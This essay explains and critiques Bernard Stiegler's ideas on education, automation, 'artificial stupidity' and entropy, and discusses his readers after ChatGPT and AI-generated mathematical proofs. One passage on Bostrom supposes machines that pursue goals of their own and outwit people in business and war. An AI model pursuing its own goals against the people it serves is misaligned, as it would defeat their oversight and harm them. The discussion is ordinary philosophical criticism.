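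Stiegler is more cautious about schools. He told Simanowski that children should master grammar and spelling first, and then learn the media in historical order, from drawing to writing to photography. They would not use computers until 15 or 16. The aim is for them to understand what a computer is. His reason for wanting them to read and write well first is clear enough, but the historical order is harder to defend, since children can learn to use a pencil without first learning to carve clay tablets. Most will also have used a phone at home, without a teacher's help, long before they turn 15.

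Stiegler wanted students to use devices such as laptops in ways that strengthen attention, whereas Olivier mentions that some universities had banned laptops from lecture rooms. Ross mentions new software, and even hardware, that would let students and teachers produce knowledge together. Stiegler also borrowed the psychologist Kurt Lewin's idea of "action research", in which people outside the university join a research team because they care about the problem. For instance, a nurse might help to study a hospital's scheduling program, and would know things about it that its designers don't.

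Benson doubts that any of this can start inside the academy. He says academics have repeatedly failed to defend themselves and increasingly serve financial interests. He recalls that Plato moved Socrates' arguments from the public square into a more exclusive private space. He thinks philosophers should now return to the square, which includes the internet, even if most of the ideas there are weak and short-lived.

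Stiegler's career partly supports Benson. In 2010 he founded a philosophy school in the small town of Épineuil-le-Fleuriel, open to local secondary school pupils as well as doctoral students. In April 2012 he presented his argument at the World Wide Web conference in Lyon. His talk, *Die Aufklärung. In the Age of Philosophical Engineering* (2013), treats digital technology as the latest stage of writing, which could destroy the mind or renew it.

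But when Benson calls the internet "relatively" unpoliced, he underrates the companies that run most of the places where people argue online. They decide which posts people see and profit from the distraction he complains about. Wikipedia is a better model for his purposes. Its volunteers check one another's work in public, and Stiegler praised what they had created with the help of bots. But the volunteers rely heavily on published scholarship, so the public square still needs somebody to do the slow research.

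### Internation and interscience

Stiegler also wanted universities to cooperate across borders, which the last two chapters call "internation" and "interscience". "Internation" comes from Marcel Mauss, the French anthropologist best known for his study of gifts. According to *Techniques of the Nation* (Cras, Vollgraff and Geoghegan, 2026), Mauss probably conceived his book on the nation while fighting in the First World War. He wrote most of it around 1920, as the League of Nations was starting work, and meant it as a political intervention, but he never finished it.

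Mauss was a socialist, and many of his Marxist comrades expected the workers' movement to leave nations behind. In *The Internation and Internationalism*, Stiegler (2019) reads him as warning them against this. An internation is a union of nations that cooperate closely without dissolving into one another. Mauss writes in *La Nation (Excerpts)* (2026) that nations "are not alone in the world", and that how they manage their relations with other societies is one of the dominant facts of their life. Stiegler admits that the internation "barely amounts to a thesis" in Mauss, who outlined it in a single paragraph, so most of the theory is Stiegler's own. Ross explains that for Stiegler the variety of local knowledge is a form of wealth, which exchange between nations should increase.

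Interscience is presumably the same arrangement among researchers. Linguists in Lyon and Nanjing might study how one translation program handles French and Chinese, each drawing on their own tradition of grammar, and then compare their findings. University rankings discourage this by rewarding everyone for publishing in the same English-language journals. In the 2016 interview, Stiegler said he was trying to build a worldwide consortium for digital studies with English, Italian and German colleagues, and thought that China might take part.

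The ninth chapter's title adds "intergeneration", which extends cooperation to people of different ages. A discipline lasts only if young people learn it well enough to argue with their teachers, much as adolescents have to argue with their parents.

A defence of national knowledge can sound like nationalism, and in 2019 Marine Le Pen's far-right party, National Rally, campaigned for what it called localism. Stiegler objected that its programme still amounted to scapegoating immigrants. An internation needs foreigners, since a nation that shuts them out has nobody to exchange knowledge with.

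Local variety also matters more in some subjects than in others. French and German lawyers interpret different legal codes and can learn a lot from comparing them. In geometry, Euclid proved Pythagoras's theorem by a chain of deductions about areas, while Chinese mathematicians of the third century proved it by cutting up squares and rearranging the pieces. A student gains from knowing both proofs, but the theorem is the same.

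## From systemic stupidity to artificial stupidity, 2015 to 2026

In *Automatic Society* (2015), Stiegler turned to the software that was taking over decisions at work and in the market. He worried about automatic processes that people can no longer interrupt, but he did not object to automation as such. Crogan explains that Stiegler thought human autonomy always includes automatic elements. A fluent speaker, for instance, can concentrate on what to say because she doesn't have to think about grammar.

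### Analysis and interpretation

In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler uses Kant's distinction between understanding and reason to say where automation has to stop. Understanding analyses things by sorting them into categories, which computers can do. Reason interprets the results, which means choosing between possibilities that the records leave open and sometimes inventing a new category. Stiegler says that people can never delegate reason.

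In 1981, doctors in Los Angeles treated five young men for a rare pneumonia. A program that sorted patients by diagnosis would have correctly filed them all under pneumonia. The doctors asked why previously healthy young men had this illness, and their inquiry led to the first published report on AIDS.

For Stiegler, other experts have to recognise a new category before it counts as knowledge. He accepts that a machine may do some of the checking, but insists that people do any that involves interpretation.

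Stiegler was partly answering Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, who argued in 2008 that scientists with enough data no longer needed theories. The mortgage models that failed in the same period are good evidence against Anderson's claim.

Stiegler also argues that platforms influence users before they can reflect, because digital signals travel about four million times faster than nerve impulses. A platform combines the traces users leave when they click or search with other people's traces, then sends back suggestions that change what the users expect and want. The difference in speed proves little by itself, because a pocket calculator is also faster than its user and doesn't harm her judgement. The argument is stronger where a system is designed to keep people from pausing, as when the next video starts automatically.

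### Functional and systemic stupidity

The management scholars Mats Alvesson and André Spicer had coined the term "functional stupidity" in *A Stupidity-Based Theory of Organizations* (2012). They meant that organisations discourage intelligent employees from asking for reasons, which often helps the organisation run smoothly. For example, a consultant might doubt that a new slogan will raise sales but say nothing, which lets the meeting finish on time.

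Stiegler says that systemic stupidity "goes well beyond" this, because digital systems bypass deliberation in everyone from consumers to speculators. The consultant still has doubts that she could voice later, but when a program rejects a loan application in one second, there may be nobody at the bank who has formed an opinion about the borrower.

This is a useful distinction, but Stiegler doesn't keep to it. In the same essay he calls systemic stupidity "functional", and by 2018 he was citing Alvesson and Spicer as describing artificial stupidity. The two need different remedies. A firm can reduce functional stupidity by rewarding employees who ask awkward questions, but this doesn't affect decisions that no employee makes.

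### The Shanghai lecture

Stiegler (2018) set out the idea of artificial stupidity in a lecture in Shanghai on 23 November 2018. He starts from intelligence in general, which he defines as whatever directs behaviour towards a goal. It doesn't have to be conscious, so even a plant has some.

He then claims that all noetic intelligence, the capacity for thought and reason, is artificial. People learned to think with things they had made, from cave paintings to writing, telescopes and calculating machines. Stiegler calls this exosomatization, the production of organs outside the body, an idea he takes from the biologist Alfred Lotka. Hawks evolved sharp eyes over millions of years, whereas an astronomer can buy a telescope. Lotka already saw a danger in this, writing in 1945 that knowledge, in the sense of adjusting actions to the good of the species, has "gone awry in the schemes of men" (quoted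 in Ross, 2023, *Too Soon / Too Late*).

The next premise is that any such organ is a pharmakon, so it can turn against its makers. Stiegler says natural intelligence can fail, which ultimately means dying, but cannot be stupid. He concludes that artificial intelligence always brings the possibility of artificial stupidity, which, by destroying knowledge, "persists in accelerating entropy instead of deferring it".

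Stiegler's argument shows that artificial stupidity is possible wherever people use tools, but not that computers make it more likely. If "artificial" covers everything from flint tools to the alphabet, a person with an encyclopedia runs the same risk as a person with a search engine. To show that computers increase the risk, he needs facts about particular machines. His claim about natural intelligence is also doubtful, since a bee that visits an empty flower has failed but flies on to the next.

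Stiegler was writing four years before ChatGPT, and the machines he meant were networked platforms. He used "AI" to mean a network of about three and a half billion people whose traces the platforms collect and exploit. He calls these traces "digital pheromones", after the scent an ant leaves when it finds food. Other ants follow the scent and strengthen it, and a trail forms without any ant deciding where it should go. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had feared that his science could lead to a "fascist ant-state", and Stiegler thinks people could sink to that level if they give up their knowledge.

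*The Pharmacological Significance of Mechanical Intelligence and Artificial Stupidity* (Mróz, 2019) gives a more everyday example. Someone buys a watch on Amazon, and the site recommends more watches. The buyer no longer wants a watch, but one of these may catch his eye and make him want another.

Mróz also sorts the uses of the term "artificial stupidity" into those about machines, those about people and those about the global economy. Stiegler uses it in all three ways. He applies it to people whose attention breaks down under too much information, to "social cooling" (the caution of people who know that companies record what they do), to software that sets traps for its users, and even to deliberate imperfection. IRCAM, a music research institute in Paris that he had once directed, created software that sang the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute* with only perfectly correct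 notes, and he says the result was unbearable.

It is hard to see why one term should cover all of these. A few faults would have improved the aria, while a trap harms the person it catches. Lushetich uses the term differently, for bad programming and rigid automatic decisions. One of her examples, an online form that lists the United Kingdom under B for "Britain", is annoying but doesn't make the person filling it in forget anything. The meaning worth keeping is the destruction of people's knowledge, because only that follows from Stiegler's argument.

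### Kelly and Bostrom on superintelligence

Stiegler was much less interested in machines that might become smarter than humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew intelligence as a single scale that runs from small animals to geniuses. In an article that Stiegler quotes at length, the American writer Kevin Kelly called this a misconception. Kelly pointed out that bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as humans have. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic. If there are many kinds of intelligence, it is unclear what "smarter than humans" means.

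Bostrom's worry survives this objection. He himself distinguished between superintelligences that are faster than human minds, larger in number, or better in quality. A machine that is bad at finding acorns could also still outwit people in business and war.

Stiegler agrees with Kelly that intelligence takes many forms, but complains that Kelly sees only functions, such as memory or deduction, which a single brain or machine can perform. In his view, faculties such as judgement are social, and depend on other people and the records they leave. Kelly remarks that engineers achieved flight by bolting propellers to fixed wings, which no bird has. Stiegler answers that Kelly is describing exosomatization without recognising it. He says people have always built machines to outdo themselves, since nobody would bother to make a bow and arrow slower than a human.

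His complaint against Kelly is fair. A library holds knowledge that no single brain could, and people need institutions to make use of it. But this doesn't address Bostrom's worry about machines that, unlike a bow, pursue goals of their own.

### Can anyone measure this entropy?

Stiegler's definition of artificial stupidity depends on entropy. In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer sees. Milk spreads through coffee because there are far more ways for the two to be mixed than separate. Living things resist this kind of disorder locally by taking in energy. Stiegler thinks knowledge helps a society resist disorder in a similar way, and he calls this resistance "negentropy".

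Alombert (2021), who worked with Stiegler, distinguishes three kinds of entropy. The first is the degradation of energy, which physicists can measure. The second is the dispersal of natural resources and the loss of biodiversity, for which ecologists have several indexes. The third is the weakening of social institutions, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

One could try a measure from information theory. Claude Shannon defined the entropy of a set of outcomes as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Suppose an audience divides equally among eight films. Each has a probability of 1/8, so H is 3 bits. If a recommendation system then sends 93 per cent of viewers to one film and 1 per cent to each of the others, H falls to about 0.56 bits.

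When everyone's taste becomes the same, Stiegler would say that entropy has risen, but Shannon's measure of entropy goes down. Ecologists use Shannon's formula to measure biodiversity, and for them too a higher number means more variety. Stiegler could reply that by entropy he means the audience's loss of its capacity to produce anything new. He also says that "what appears entropic from one angle is negentropic from another angle", so someone would have to choose an angle before judging whether a platform does harm. Stiegler admits that measuring negentropy is a problem.

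Stiegler's entropy is therefore a figure of speech when applied to society. Ross traces its first meaning to Stiegler's years in prison, where he realised that a person either rises or falls, and that staying the same means going backwards. This moral observation doesn't depend on physics. Researchers don't need physics to study the loss of knowledge either, because they can test what people can do after the machine is taken away.

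### A growing certainty

Some of Stiegler's colleagues came to think that his arguments didn't justify his language. Moore, who worked with Stiegler on his last collective book, finds the late work dogmatically certain. His *Crediting Stiegler* (2024) introduces a journal issue in which others make similar complaints. David-François Sebbah hears an "almost oracular tone". Jean-Hugues Barthélémy says that from about 2010 Stiegler coined words without developing them into concepts, and referred readers to future books that never appeared.

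Moore points out the irony that Stiegler accused computational capitalism of the same blind certainty. He suggests that Stiegler was exhausted, and that people under strain cling to positions they have staked their identity on. This may explain the tone, but it doesn't show which of the claims are wrong.

Alexandre Moatti had been harsher in *Bernard Stiegler : lost in disruption ?*, published in the online journal *Carnet Zilsel* in 2017. He argued that Stiegler's public statements over the previous five years were closer to ideology than to rational thought. He counted more than 30 books since 1994, which does work out to about one every nine months. That pace would help explain the unfinished concepts.

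Moatti also accuses Stiegler of jargon, and quotes a sentence about "idiolectal" categories and "circuits of transindividuation". The sentence makes sense, but the idea is much plainer than the wording. It means roughly that people think by connecting categories from their own memories with recorded traces, and so add to the meanings they share with others.

Stiegler tried out his remedies. He wanted algorithms to support public deliberation, and an income for people who develop useful knowledge, modelled on the French scheme that supports performing artists between jobs. He and his colleagues planned a ten-year experiment in Plaine Commune, a district north of Paris. Moore reports that Stiegler privately dismissed the experiment as a failure and blamed poor funding and short-term politics.

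Its most visible project was a clinic for families whose young children spent too much time on screens. The clinic's achievements include a babysitting network, which it set up after realising that exhausted parents were relying on tablets and television. The network falls far short of a new economy, but it came from asking people what they needed.

### Stiegler's readers after ChatGPT

Stiegler died in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. In a memorial lecture on the third anniversary of Stiegler's death, Ross compares three philosophical views of the program. Catherine Malabou had come to see "a creative dimension" in machine learning, such as in new moves in the board game go. Anne Alombert and Giuseppe Longo replied that machines don't learn or invent, and that ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question only because programmers added an element of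 chance. Yuk Hui took a middle position, arguing that these programs do more than follow instructions because they use feedback to improve their own decisions.

Ross mostly sides with Alombert and Longo. A person who plays a record twice has a different experience the second time, because the first hearing has changed them. An old memory may also come back with a new meaning. Ross thinks this has nothing to do with what AI does, since a program receives data already structured in a form it can process.

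The contrast is less sharp than Ross suggests. If a user shows a chatbot the same poem twice in one conversation, its second reply will usually depend on the first. Ross is more convincing about aims. People can revise what they want from life after hearing a piece of music, and he sees nothing comparable in a program.

*The machines never stop. On the slippery slope of artificial intelligence* (Ferrara, 2025) focuses more on the users. Ferrara speaks of "cognitive proletarianisation" and supports the idea with psychological research, which Stiegler rarely did. In one study he cites, people who wrote with the help of generative AI immediately produced better work but did not gain more knowledge. In another, people trusted advice more when they believed it came from an algorithm. Ferrara thinks these tendencies reinforce each other, because the more people rely on AI, the less able they are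 to check it and the more they have to trust it.

He draws a good practical conclusion from this. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but a doctor can overrule a program's diagnosis only if she still knows how to make one herself. The slippery slope is harder to establish. Ferrara grants that moderate use can improve thinking and that a user's expertise matters. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to show a slide that continues over generations.

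### Can people delegate invention?

Recent results in mathematics test Stiegler's "never". On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

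Another AI system discovered a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible, according to Quanta Magazine. In both cases a machine found what specialists had not been able to, which comes close to the kind of invention Stiegler thought only people could achieve. But a proof or an example is not yet a new category, so neither result quite refutes him.

Stiegler could still say that a person, Subhash Khot, posed the Unique Games problem and that people decided it was important. He could also say that mathematicians know the proof is correct because Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified it, and that he had allowed machines to do this kind of checking. But people had barely begun to interpret the proof. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs, and Moshkovitz compared this one to the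 writing of someone on psychedelics.

This saves part of his position, since people still have to make sense of the proof. But he thought that new categories come out of interpretation, and here the invention came first. He also didn't foresee a case like this. The proletarians he describes lose knowledge that they or their predecessors once had, whereas nobody had ever known this proof.

The gap could become very large. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 20 months, not counting any time spent understanding the proof.

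So far the shock has not made mathematicians give up. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the Unique Games proof spread.

### Testing for lost knowledge

An invented example can show why Stiegler's claim about lost knowledge is harder to test than it looks. Two schools give their pupils the same AI tutor for mathematics. In the first, a teacher leads the class in using it, and the average exam mark rises from 60 to 66. In the second, pupils use it alone at home, and the average falls from 60 to 52.

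Stiegler would have expected something like this, since only the first school had a teacher to guide the pupils. A pupil learns the tutor's method again for herself when she has to explain it to the class, but not when she copies the answer.

But these marks would not show that the teacher made the difference. The pupils at the first school might have been keener to begin with, or the tutor might have replaced weaker lessons there. The idea of the pharmakon would also have fitted the opposite results just as well. A fairer test would give similar classes the same tutor, choose at random which teachers lead its use, and examine all the pupils months later without the tutor.
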